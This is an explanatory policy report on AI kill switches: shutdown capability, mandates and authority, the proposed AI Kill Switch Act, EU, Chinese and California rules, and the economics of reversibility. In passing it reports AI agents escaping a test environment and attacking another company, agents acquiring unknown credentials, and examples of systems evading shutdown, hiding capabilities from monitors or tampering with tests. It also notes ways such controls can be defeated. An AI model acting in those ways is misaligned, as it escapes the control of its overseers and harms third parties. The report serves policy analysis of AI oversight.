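# Do AI kill switches slow deployment or make it possible?

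## What an AI kill switch is

An AI kill switch is any way to quickly stop or restrict an AI system during an emergency. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The same month, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest AI developers to maintain a working way to shut down their systems and would let the federal government order them to use it.

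People on both sides of the bill argued about speed as well as safety. In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group The AI Policy Network, said, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* predicts the opposite, that mandatory switches would "undercut U.S. AI leadership". Its title refers to a government encryption chip of 1993.

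A large AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training. To use the model, someone loads the file onto specialised chips and runs it, which is called inference. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run many copies at once on servers in data centres. Customers send requests to those servers through an app or a programming interface (API), but never receive the model itself. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act, for instance by running code, sending messages or moving money. It does this using tools and credentials (the passwords, tokens and keys that other computers accept as proof of permission). Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on a machine they choose.

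This arrangement has no equivalent of the red button on a factory wall. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, an article for *Scientific American*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who describes the factory version as one big switch that stops every machine and the AI version as "more of an aspiration than a reality". Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that "an ecosystem of actions" would be a better description. In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji keep the popular name but define it broadly, as an emergency shutdown system that lets an organisation rapidly halt processes it believes are contributing to an ongoing harmful event. They take the idea from refineries and chemical plants, where automatic systems halt a process when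 conditions become hazardous.

People use a kill switch on suspicion, often before they have the facts. Because that definition says "believes", it still counts as a kill switch if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. The definition also includes measures well short of full shutdown. Engineers and legislators speak of a graduated response, which runs from slowing a system, through suspending accounts or functions, to shutting it down completely.

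### Capability, mandate and authority

A shutdown capability is the technical ability to stop a system, regardless of who holds it or whether a law requires it. A shutdown mandate is a developer's legal duty to maintain that ability. A shutdown authority is a government's legal power to order that a system be stopped or restricted. The AI Kill Switch Act would combine all three, which is one reason people arguing about it often misunderstand each other.

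Many developers already have this capability, though no law requires it. David Kertai notes in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026) that AI companies can build tools to shut down their own services, limit how fast customers send requests, or cut off individual users. OpenAI went further after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an AI monitor now reads the written reasoning of OpenAI's agents and alerts staff to apparent danger, and staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. When Lieu's office announced the bill, it said no existing rule requires developers of powerful models to maintain a working ability to intervene.

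A requirement to build a kill switch, without a state power to order its use, exists so far only as a proposal. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to convene experts who would recommend changes to state law within two months. The ideas listed included a kill switch for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) describes a switch that companies would have to develop, with an independent organisation continually checking that it works. The plan includes no power for the state to order a shutdown, though Kertai reads it differently and groups it with federal bills that do contain such a power. If California passed the plan as announced, the developer alone would decide when to use the switch.

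On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the department relied on export-control law, whose application to a model on American servers is legally unsettled. No statute had required Anthropic to build a kill switch, but it could already shut off the models because it controlled access to them. It shut them off for everyone because it could not verify its users' nationality at scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). How many users a shutdown affects therefore depends on which users the developer's systems can single out, as well as on what the government asks for.

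### Where to stop a system, and what else stops with it

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by "intervention level", from the hardware up to the software through which an AI system acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control over the switch, which may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) name the owners for six escalating responses, from monitoring to cutting power from the grid. Together, the two accounts give roughly the following picture.

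| Level | Who controls it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| Agent credentials | The firm running the agent; cloud providers and others that issue the credentials | The agent's legitimate tasks, and any other program using the same credentials |
| Account | The company providing access to the model | Everything else that the customer runs through that account |
| Model service | The developer, where it hosts the model | Every customer's use of that model |
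| Network | Developers and cloud providers; internet carriers and exchanges for a wider block | All other traffic on the blocked connections |
| Chip or data centre | The data-centre operator; the electricity company for grid power | Every other job on the same hardware |

Blocking an agent's credentials leaves the model running but locks it out of other people's systems. The software company Salesforce sells Agent Kill Switch, which according to Axios lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Such a control has to sit outside the model, and TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* places it in a separate system beyond the model's "reasoning loop" so that the agent cannot disable it. But an operator can revoke only the credentials it knows about, and Colgan and colleagues note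 that AI agents have already acquired and used credentials, tokens and accounts unknown to their operators.

If someone is misusing a commercial model and the developer can identify the account responsible, the developer can suspend that account. If the developer cannot identify the account, or if the model itself is at fault, it can stop inference for all customers at once. This works as long as every copy of the model runs on machines the developer controls.

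At lower levels, someone other than the developer controls the switch. A network operator can block one internet address or many. A wide block is hard to complete, because the authorities would have to reach many private companies and a single missed route would leave the system connected. For data centres, the 2025 paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists kill switches in the chips and limits on interconnects, the links that allow many chips to work as one machine. Cutting the electricity may not work quickly. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

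Feldgoise and colleagues stress that each level in the table includes both targeted and broad options. An operator can disconnect one chip or a whole building, and disconnecting one chip may disrupt far fewer people than shutting down a popular model would. The levels therefore don't form a simple scale of severity. In the first hours, responders may not have the information they need to choose well, such as where the incident originates, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and how to contact whoever controls that measure.

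### Cases at the edge of the definition

Using an AI kill switch is technically much the same as shutting down a model routinely, and differs only in speed and reason. Companies often stop AI systems for reasons unrelated to danger. A developer that retires an old model on a date announced months earlier has not used a kill switch, since there is no emergency and customers have time to move. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 does count as using one, because the government invoked national security and the models went offline without warning.

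Rolling back to an older model in an emergency also fits the definition, though less obviously. If a developer finds a dangerous fault in a new version and redirects its customers' requests to the previous one, the faulty model stops while the service continues. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists a move to "a backup system or an earlier version" among its graduated measures. This may be the least disruptive measure for a hospital or bank that depends on the service. Rolling back helps only if the older version lacks the fault and the developer has kept it ready to run.

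The same bill would require developers to be able to suspend a single account, whether for a suspected breach of the terms of service or for something far worse. Suspending a user for not paying is ordinary administration, but suspending one who is directing an agent against a water utility is a very narrow emergency stop. Kill switches therefore range from the suspension of one account to a sudden national outage, and the wider debate depends on which of these people picture. It is hard to see how suspending one account could slow an industry, or how a sudden national outage could encourage one.

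### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

Every request to a hosted model passes through servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and either can refuse it. A downloaded model's weights are stored and run on the user's own or rented machine, which doesn't need to contact the developer. The developer or a host such as Hugging Face can delete the weights from its website, but this only makes new downloads harder. Existing copies keep working, and their owners can copy them again. Shipping the weights with software that checks in with the developer before each use would not help much, because the weights are only numbers and a user can run them with other software that omits the check.

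Whoever runs the machine can switch off the copy on it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" because "you literally unplug a cable". He called doing the same across the world "an almost impossible thing to do". Part of the difficulty is finding the machines. Colgan and colleagues explain that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the places that could train one.

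Closed models can similarly end up beyond their developer's control. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that licenses its unpublished weights to a mid-sized firm, which trains them further and builds an agent on rented servers. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware, so the developer could not carry out a government order to shut the agent down.

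Controls inside the chip could reach downloaded copies because they act on the machine, not the model. Nitzberg suggests a keep-alive signal, in which the chip stops unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. With an ordinary kill signal, the chip runs until it is told to stop, so a user can defeat the control by disconnecting the machine. The keep-alive design prevents this, but if the messages failed for some innocent reason, it would cause false stops, shutting chips down when there was no danger. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips with a comparable "operating license" in 2024. According to Axios, the center thinks existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attack, and countries would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge AI chips contained it.

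### Three questions in one dispute

Beall and the CyberScoop opinion piece mostly address different questions, though they appear to disagree. Beall said that developers "who can monitor and shut down their agents" will ship faster and enter higher-stakes markets. This is a version of the enabling argument, which holds that having a shutdown capability lets developers deploy AI sooner, more widely or in riskier settings. The CyberScoop piece objects to a law that makes companies build the switch, and warns that foreign governments might avoid American AI because Washington might use it. This is the burden argument, which holds that a mandate or an authority slows AI development or deployment by more than its safety benefit justifies. Both arguments could be correct, since developers might benefit from switches they design themselves but lose foreign customers because the US government could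 also order a shutdown.

A kill switch's effect on the speed of deployment is also separate from its effect on safety. If customers trust a switch too much, it could speed up deployment while making it more dangerous. A switch that works but shuts the system down too often could make the system safer but hardly worth using.

Whether the law should require a switch is a separate question. If a switch's benefits to developers outweigh the expense of building it, they have a reason to build one without a mandate, and supporters of a mandate need to explain what the law would add. Vermeer's remarks to Hall suggest one answer. A shutdown hurts a company's operations and competitive position, he said, so the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch" even where building one is trivial. This concern is about companies not using a switch they already have, so it supports government authority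 over shutdowns more directly than a duty to build switches. Such an authority would need rules, and *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) finds that lawmakers have yet to make clear who would activate a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

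## What laws and bills require

As of early December 2026, no American law requires developers of frontier models to be able to shut them down, or expressly authorizes an official to order a shutdown. The European Union and China have rules that come closer, though they cover different systems and dangers. American proposals have multiplied since July, and they differ most in what must happen before an official may act.

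### California's vetoed shutdown clause

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which came close to becoming law in 2024, would have required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a large model. The requirement would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. A full shutdown meant ending training and stopping all copies of the model, including modified versions, that the developer controlled. The definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded, which developers of open-weight models have no way to shut down.

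SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to have a similar ability to shut down a customer's models. But it would not have given any official the power to order a shutdown. The state attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law and asked a court for an injunction, a slower remedy. Besides the shutdown clause, the bill included safety protocols, risk assessments and third-party audits, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly.

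Governor Newsom vetoed the whole bill in September 2024. R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* quotes his complaint that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI. He was objecting to the bill's breadth, which leaves open whether he would have signed a shutdown clause on its own.

In May 2024, while California was still debating SB 1047, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They voluntarily promised to set thresholds for severe risks and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. They did not commit to maintaining a way to stop a model already in use, although some news reports called the agreement a kill-switch pledge.

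After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) focused on transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The law that followed, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), has no shutdown clause. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Developers therefore don't have to include a shutdown procedure in their framework, but they must follow one if they do.

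### European and Chinese rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a stop function only for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or help to run critical infrastructure. The supplier must design the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. In engineering, a safe state is one in which the stopped system and whatever depends on it do no further harm. The overseer usually works for the business using the system, so a bank could stop its own loan-scoring tool while the underlying model continued to serve everyone else.

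The rule does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery and medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

For frontier models, the same Act gives the European Commission power to intervene but doesn't require developers to build a way to stop a model quickly. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

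China's binding rules are mainly about unlawful content. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it. The provider must also restrict or cut off users who use its service to break the law. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, regulators can order it to suspend the service. Neither the provider's duty to stop nor the regulators' power to suspend was designed for a model that escapes its operator's control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version came out in September 2025, does address that danger. It advises keeping people able to step in and halt a system, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

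### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would apply to

The AI Kill Switch Act, or H.R. 9917, would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under the U.S. Congress text dated 13 July 2026, a company would have to meet every one of these conditions before the law applied to it:

- It operates a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one.
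- It offers that technology to others through an API, a hosted service or a similar mechanism.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A covered system is one developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The text requires a company to meet both the revenue and computing thresholds, though some press reports join them with "or", which would include companies that meet only one.

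These conditions would not cover a new company with a very powerful model but few customers, or a company that used its model only internally. For a large firm, only revenue from the technology counts, not total revenue. A software company could fall under the law without training a model if it earned enough from a product built on someone else's.

It is unclear whether "such technology" means a particular model or a company's covered AI systems in general. If it means a particular model, the law might not apply to a model released this year until the following January, because that model had no revenue last year. If it means a company's systems in general, there would be no such delay. CISA could settle the matter, because the bill requires it to revise the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden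 on small businesses and the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security.

### What companies would have to be able to do

CISA would also have 90 days to issue rules requiring a company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The accounts would include any that the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as risky.

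The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu described the bill as requiring developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut" down their systems. Throttling, or slowing a system, isn't one of the four mandatory abilities. It is part of the graduated response, along with switching to a backup or older version and disabling a single capability. CISA must consider requiring this response but could leave it out. It would also have to consider whether any such measure might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill's burden on developers therefore depends a good deal on rules that haven't been written yet. A company that could only switch everything off for everyone would fail the account-suspension requirement, but it might not need any of the finer controls.

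### When the government could order a shutdown

The government could issue an order only after a "covered incident". The bill recognises four kinds, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
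- a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires any harm. The fourth could be very broad. Its examples are serious, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights or defying instructions in critical infrastructure, but its general wording covers any unintended goal. A coding agent that tampers with a test to pass it is arguably pursuing one. An official who read the clause literally could treat fairly ordinary misbehaviour as a covered incident. The main restraint would be the requirement that any order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

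The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a company to act. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would check compliance by audit or inspection, and Congress would receive a report.

A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours could thus be offline for a week before its request was decided. It could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order, and the text does not require it to wait for the Secretary first. The text sets no deadline for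 the court and no date on which an order expires, so a mistaken shutdown could last until the Secretary or a judge ended it.

The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for breaking the law and $20 million a day for defying an order. CISA would have to hold a hearing before imposing either penalty, and a company that fixed a minor or technical violation within 30 days of discovering it would owe nothing. The larger penalty would deter some companies more than others. A developer at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the maximum penalty would be more than fourteen times its daily revenue. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns about $55 million a day, so paying the fine would be cheaper than shutting down. The department could then ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

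### Three cases that test the wording

The bill might not cover an attack by AI agents that escape during a test, because it excludes structured testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill defines red-teaming, or deliberately provoking a system to find its flaws, as taking place in "a controlled environment". An official could argue that agents attacking another company's servers are no longer in one. The developer could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and that its agents were still working on the test. Roll Call reports that CISA would determine which incidents the bill covered, but the text only lets CISA revise the definitions of covered companies and systems, so the dispute would probably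 end up in court. The bill could remove the doubt by stating that an incident stops being a test once it affects outsiders.

A company that only publishes open weights for anyone to download might not meet the second condition for coverage, because that is not obviously the same as offering a hosted service. A company that also sold access through an API could be covered if it earned enough. If ordered to "shut down such technology", it could stop its own servers and cut off its own customers, but it could not stop the downloaded copies. A cloud company running one of those copies might itself be covered if it earned enough from it, but smaller operators would not be. SB 1047 dealt with this by limiting the duty to models under the developer's control. H.R. 9917 leaves it to CISA, which must consider how developers make weights available when it revises the definitions.

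The hardest case is a danger that hasn't yet caused an incident. For example, researchers might find a reliable way to make a released model help design a biological weapon before anyone has used it. The graduated response is meant for this stage, since it applies where there is "evidence of a credible risk". But CISA could leave it out of the rules, and even if a company had to be able to take these measures, it isn't clear that it would have to use them. The emergency power begins only when the Secretary determines that an incident "has occurred". If a foreign government stole a model's weights, that would not count as an incident either, because the relevant example is about a system that obtains its own weights.

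The June 2026 order against Anthropic followed a report that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. That report alone would not have been a covered incident under H.R. 9917, so the bill would have given the government no new basis for the resulting shutdown, the most prominent the government has caused so far. The bill would not have prevented the shutdown either, because it does not limit existing export-control powers.

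### Other proposals in Congress

The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried a quicker route in September by seeking unanimous consent to advance the AI Emergency Button Act, but failed. A single senator can defeat such a request, so the failure is weak evidence of how a majority would vote.

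The same month, Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, allowed the government to block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills as of December. Unlike that draft, none of them would displace stronger state laws. All three would create a new regulator within the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models.

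The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, comes closest to a kill-switch law. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced it on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the law passed, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* summarises the outline as allowing such an order when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger". Unlike H.R. 9917, which applies to what has already happened, this condition covers future harm, including from a newly discovered weapon recipe. It would also leave more to the Secretary's judgement. Bureau of AI points out that the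 published summaries don't specify what evidence would be enough.

The other two bills focus on what happens before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely on independent organisations for testing. Refusing a release delays the developer and reduces its sales, but it doesn't take away a service that customers depend on, as stopping a system already used by hospitals and businesses could.

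### California returns to the idea

Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Besides the kill switch, the order asked state agencies to propose ways to require outside evaluation of models and to expand incident reports to include loss of control (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that companies be required to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and that the state be able to "order an immediate shutdown in an emergency", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers of large systems would have to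 demonstrate that they could shut them down, and that the state could order a shutdown when a company refused to contain a system that had gone awry.

The second detail matters for the argument over government misuse. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary could issue a proportionate order even if the developer was already handling the incident. California's version would let the state step in only after a company had refused to act, which leaves less room for a needless order but could lose time while officials establish the refusal. The report's proposal to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours would partly make up for this. H.R. 9917 also sets a 15-day deadline, which fits poorly with an emergency power because the Secretary cannot act on an incident without hearing of it from someone.

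Frazier complains that lawmakers have not made clear who would act, what they would shut off and when. This criticism applies more to the California recommendations than to H.R. 9917, which names the official, the available measures and the incidents it covers, although some of its definitions are loose. California has not yet written its "emergency" into statute.

The table compares the main laws with the two proposals that set out both a duty and a power.

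| Instrument | Capability | Mandate | Authority | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Full shutdown of training and of models the developer controls | Yes | None to order a shutdown directly; attorney general could go to court | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Seoul commitments | None specified | No; voluntary promise not to proceed | None | Signed in May 2024 |
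| SB 53 (California) | None specified | No | None | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseer can halt a high-risk system in a safe state | Yes | Separate powers elsewhere in the Act | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| China's generative AI measures | Stop illegal content; cut off users | Yes | Regulators can order a service suspended | In force since August 2023 |
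| H.R. 9917 (federal) | Stop inference; end or suspend access; shut down | Yes | Yes, after a covered incident | Introduced; not passed |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (California) | Shut down models, with proof that it works | Recommended | Recommended, where a company refuses to act | No bill yet |

California's legislators can propose bills once they return on 7 December. Lost Coast Outpost reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law", so the recommendations should outlast Newsom's term.

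H.R. 9917 was introduced on 23 July, according to U.S. Congress records. Lieu has since won the chair of the House Democratic Caucus and wants shutdown powers passed before the current Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If that fails, the bill will expire on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next House, which Democrats will control.

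## The argument that a shutdown capability lets deployment grow

### Schumpeter's brakes and Beall's

Mark Beall's remark about brakes resembles a well-known one by Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that there is no paradox in saying that cars travel "faster than they otherwise would because they are provided with brakes". He was defending business practices that most economists of his day condemned, such as keeping prices high or building spare capacity to fend off rivals. These practices restrict output at any given moment. But Schumpeter argued that investors commit money for years while new products and technologies could ruin them at any time, and that many would not invest without some protection. Economists already accepted patents and long-term contracts for this reason. Where a firm couldn't get a patent, he thought, the condemned practices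 could protect its investment instead, and the economy would produce more in the long run.

Schumpeter's brakes protect investors from competitors, whereas a kill switch protects customers and the public from the product. In both cases, the reasoning is that people commit more readily to a risky venture if something limits how much they can lose. Beall does not mention Schumpeter in his statement and may have reached the comparison independently.

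Schumpeter was more cautious about how far the argument applied, and both sides of the kill-switch debate could quote him. He accepted that a cartel covering the whole economy might "sabotage all progress", and said that the net effect of restrictive practices depended on the circumstances. He said his argument was not a case against state regulation, but he doubted that every government agency could be trusted to regulate sensibly.

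Beall claimed more in his full statement, which the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu published with the bill. He said, "Control systems are how every transformative technology earned the trust to scale." He predicted that developers with shutdown controls would win customers their competitors couldn't, and he called the bill itself a braking system for American AI. He was thus claiming that shutdown controls help the developers that have them, that every major technology has needed such controls, and that the law should require them. Evidence for the first claim would not establish the other two.

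### From a switch to wider deployment

The enabling argument depends on four premises:

1. Fear of large, lasting losses holds deployment back.
2. A fast stop limits those losses.
3. Developers, customers, insurers or regulators will believe that it does.
4. They will therefore allow more deployment.

Fear is only one thing that can hold back deployment. A kill switch might persuade a hospital to let an AI agent order medicines if the hospital is worried that a run of wrong orders could hurt patients, but it won't matter if the hospital has tried the agent and found it no quicker than its own pharmacists.

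A fast stop also helps only with losses that build up over time. If an agent places wrong orders all night, stopping it at midnight is much better than stopping it at dawn. A fast stop does little about an agent that publishes the hospital's patient records, because most of that harm happens at once.

A working kill switch won't increase deployment if the people who decide on deployment don't trust it. A developer may know from its own drills that it can stop a model within minutes, but a bank deciding whether to use the model hasn't seen those drills. The bank would need a demonstration, an independent test or a contract that made the developer pay if the switch failed.

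People who trust the switch may still keep deployment at the same level and enjoy the extra safety. They may also worry that a business that depends on a model will lose the service whenever someone uses the switch. TechTarget warns that kill switches can disrupt agents that are working properly. It also recommends that an agent move to a blocked or limited mode if its control system loses the network connection. With this setting, as with the keep-alive signal proposed for chips, an ordinary network failure can cause a false stop.

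### A worked example

Suppose a company would gain $100,000 from deploying an AI system, but there is a 5% chance that the system has a fault that costs $10,000 an hour until someone stops it.

Without a kill switch, the company takes 1,000 hours to find another way to stop the fault, and the damage reaches 10,000. A 5% chance of losing 10,000 is an expected loss of 500, so the deployment is worth 100 − 500 = −400 on average. A company that decides by expected value will not go ahead.

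With a switch that stops the fault after 10 hours, the damage is only 100 and the expected loss is 5, so the deployment is now worth +95. But the switch costs money to build and maintain, and false stops interrupt useful work. If these costs come to 35, the deployment is worth +60.

The value for any stopping time of T hours is:

100 − 35 − (0.05 × 10 × T) = 65 − 0.5T

In this example, the company would break even on average if it took 130 hours, or more than five days, to stop the fault.

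The result depends heavily on how likely the fault is. The table varies only that likelihood, with a stop after 10 hours.

| Chance of a fault | Value without a switch | Value with a switch | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +90 | +64.9 | Deploy without a switch |
| 0.5% | +50 | +64.5 | Deploy with a switch |
| 5% | −400 | +60 | Deploy with a switch |
| 70% | −6,900 | −5 | Don't deploy |

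If the chance of a fault is below about 0.35%, the switch costs more than it saves. Between 0.35% and 1%, the switch makes the deployment more valuable, but the company would deploy without it. Between 1% and 65%, the company deploys only if it has the switch. Above 65%, the deployment isn't worthwhile even with a switch that works in 10 hours.

The switch also has to work. At a 5% chance of a fault, the deployment loses money on average if the switch fails more than about 12% of the time and the fault then runs for the full 1,000 hours. It also loses money on average if the fault does more than 1,200 of damage before anyone can react. The example assumes that the company bears all the damage. If most of it fell on other people, the company might deploy without a switch, even though the deployment did more harm than good overall.

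### How much the argument can prove

The modest conclusion that a kill switch helps some deployments needs very little evidence. A single customer that bought an AI service because it could be stopped would be enough, and the example shows how a sensible company might make that choice.

A stronger conclusion is that high-stakes uses need a kill switch. In the 5% row, the possible damage is so large that the company won't deploy without one. The conclusion is plausible for agents that move money or control equipment, but it depends on what other safeguards are available. A bank might limit the damage just as well by capping how much an agent can transfer or by having a person approve every payment.

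Law can also make a switch necessary, whatever customers think. When Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes effect, suppliers of high-risk systems will need a stop function to sell them in Europe. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in support of Lieu's bill that advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch". He was saying what developers ought to do, not predicting that a switch would lead them to deploy more. If lawmakers adopted his view, it would immediately hold back any advanced model without a switch.

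More than a billion people already use AI, although American law contains no shutdown mandate. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) notes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch, faster than any earlier technology. This growth is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the argument, that AI can't spread at all without a kill switch. Beall came close to saying this about "every transformative technology".

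This growth is good evidence that AI can spread without a shutdown mandate. It is weaker evidence that AI can spread without a shutdown capability, because OpenAI ran ChatGPT on its own servers and could have switched it off at any time. Open-weight models are a better test because nobody can recall them, and people and businesses have still downloaded them in large numbers. These downloads show that people will accept AI with no central switch, but not that they would accept AI nobody could stop, since each user can still switch off their own copy.

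### The value of being able to pull out

For about fifty years, economists have studied the more general question of how reversibility, the degree to which a decision and its effects can be undone, changes the best time and scale for an investment.

Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, compare the ability to pull out of an investment to a put option, a contract that lets its holder sell an asset at an agreed price. A firm that can resell its machines if demand collapses has less to lose by buying them. A calculation that assumes the firm must run the machines for their whole working life leaves out the option to resell and makes the investment look worse than it is. The −400 in the worked example has the same flaw if the company could stop the fault sooner.

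Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1995), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, calculate how much this ability to pull out is worth. In their model, a firm buys equipment, learns how profitable it is, and in the next period can buy more or sell some. If the resale price rises by one dollar, the value of buying another unit today rises by γF, where F is the probability that business will be bad enough for the firm to sell and γ discounts the resale money because it would come later. With a 20% chance of selling and γ equal to 0.95, an extra dollar of resale price adds 19 cents to the value of buying now.

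The more likely an AI developer thinks it is to use a kill switch, the more it will value having one. A developer that is very confident in its model will see little benefit in one, even if that confidence is misplaced.

The option to invest later can delay investment, because a firm may prefer to wait and learn more. Dixit and Pindyck conclude that the combined effect of being able to pull out and being able to wait is generally ambiguous. A kill switch reduces a company's losses if it adopts AI agents too early, but the company may still wait because it expects next year's agents to be better and cheaper.

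The option to pull out may also be worth least when a business most needs it. Dixit and Pindyck give the example of a steelmaker that wants to sell a plant because the steel market is depressed, which is also when nobody else wants to buy one. Businesses that rely on the same AI model could face a similar problem. A single business that stops using the model can switch to a competitor's. But if a fault forces the developer to shut the model down for everyone, all its customers will need a replacement on the same day, and competitors may not have enough computing power to serve them.

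Both papers consider only the firm's profits and leave out harm to the public, which is the main reason lawmakers want kill switches. Selling equipment also recovers some of its cost, whereas shutting down a faulty model only prevents further losses. So the papers support the idea that being able to exit encourages investment, but they can't show that the extra investment is good for everyone else.

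### When harm cannot be undone

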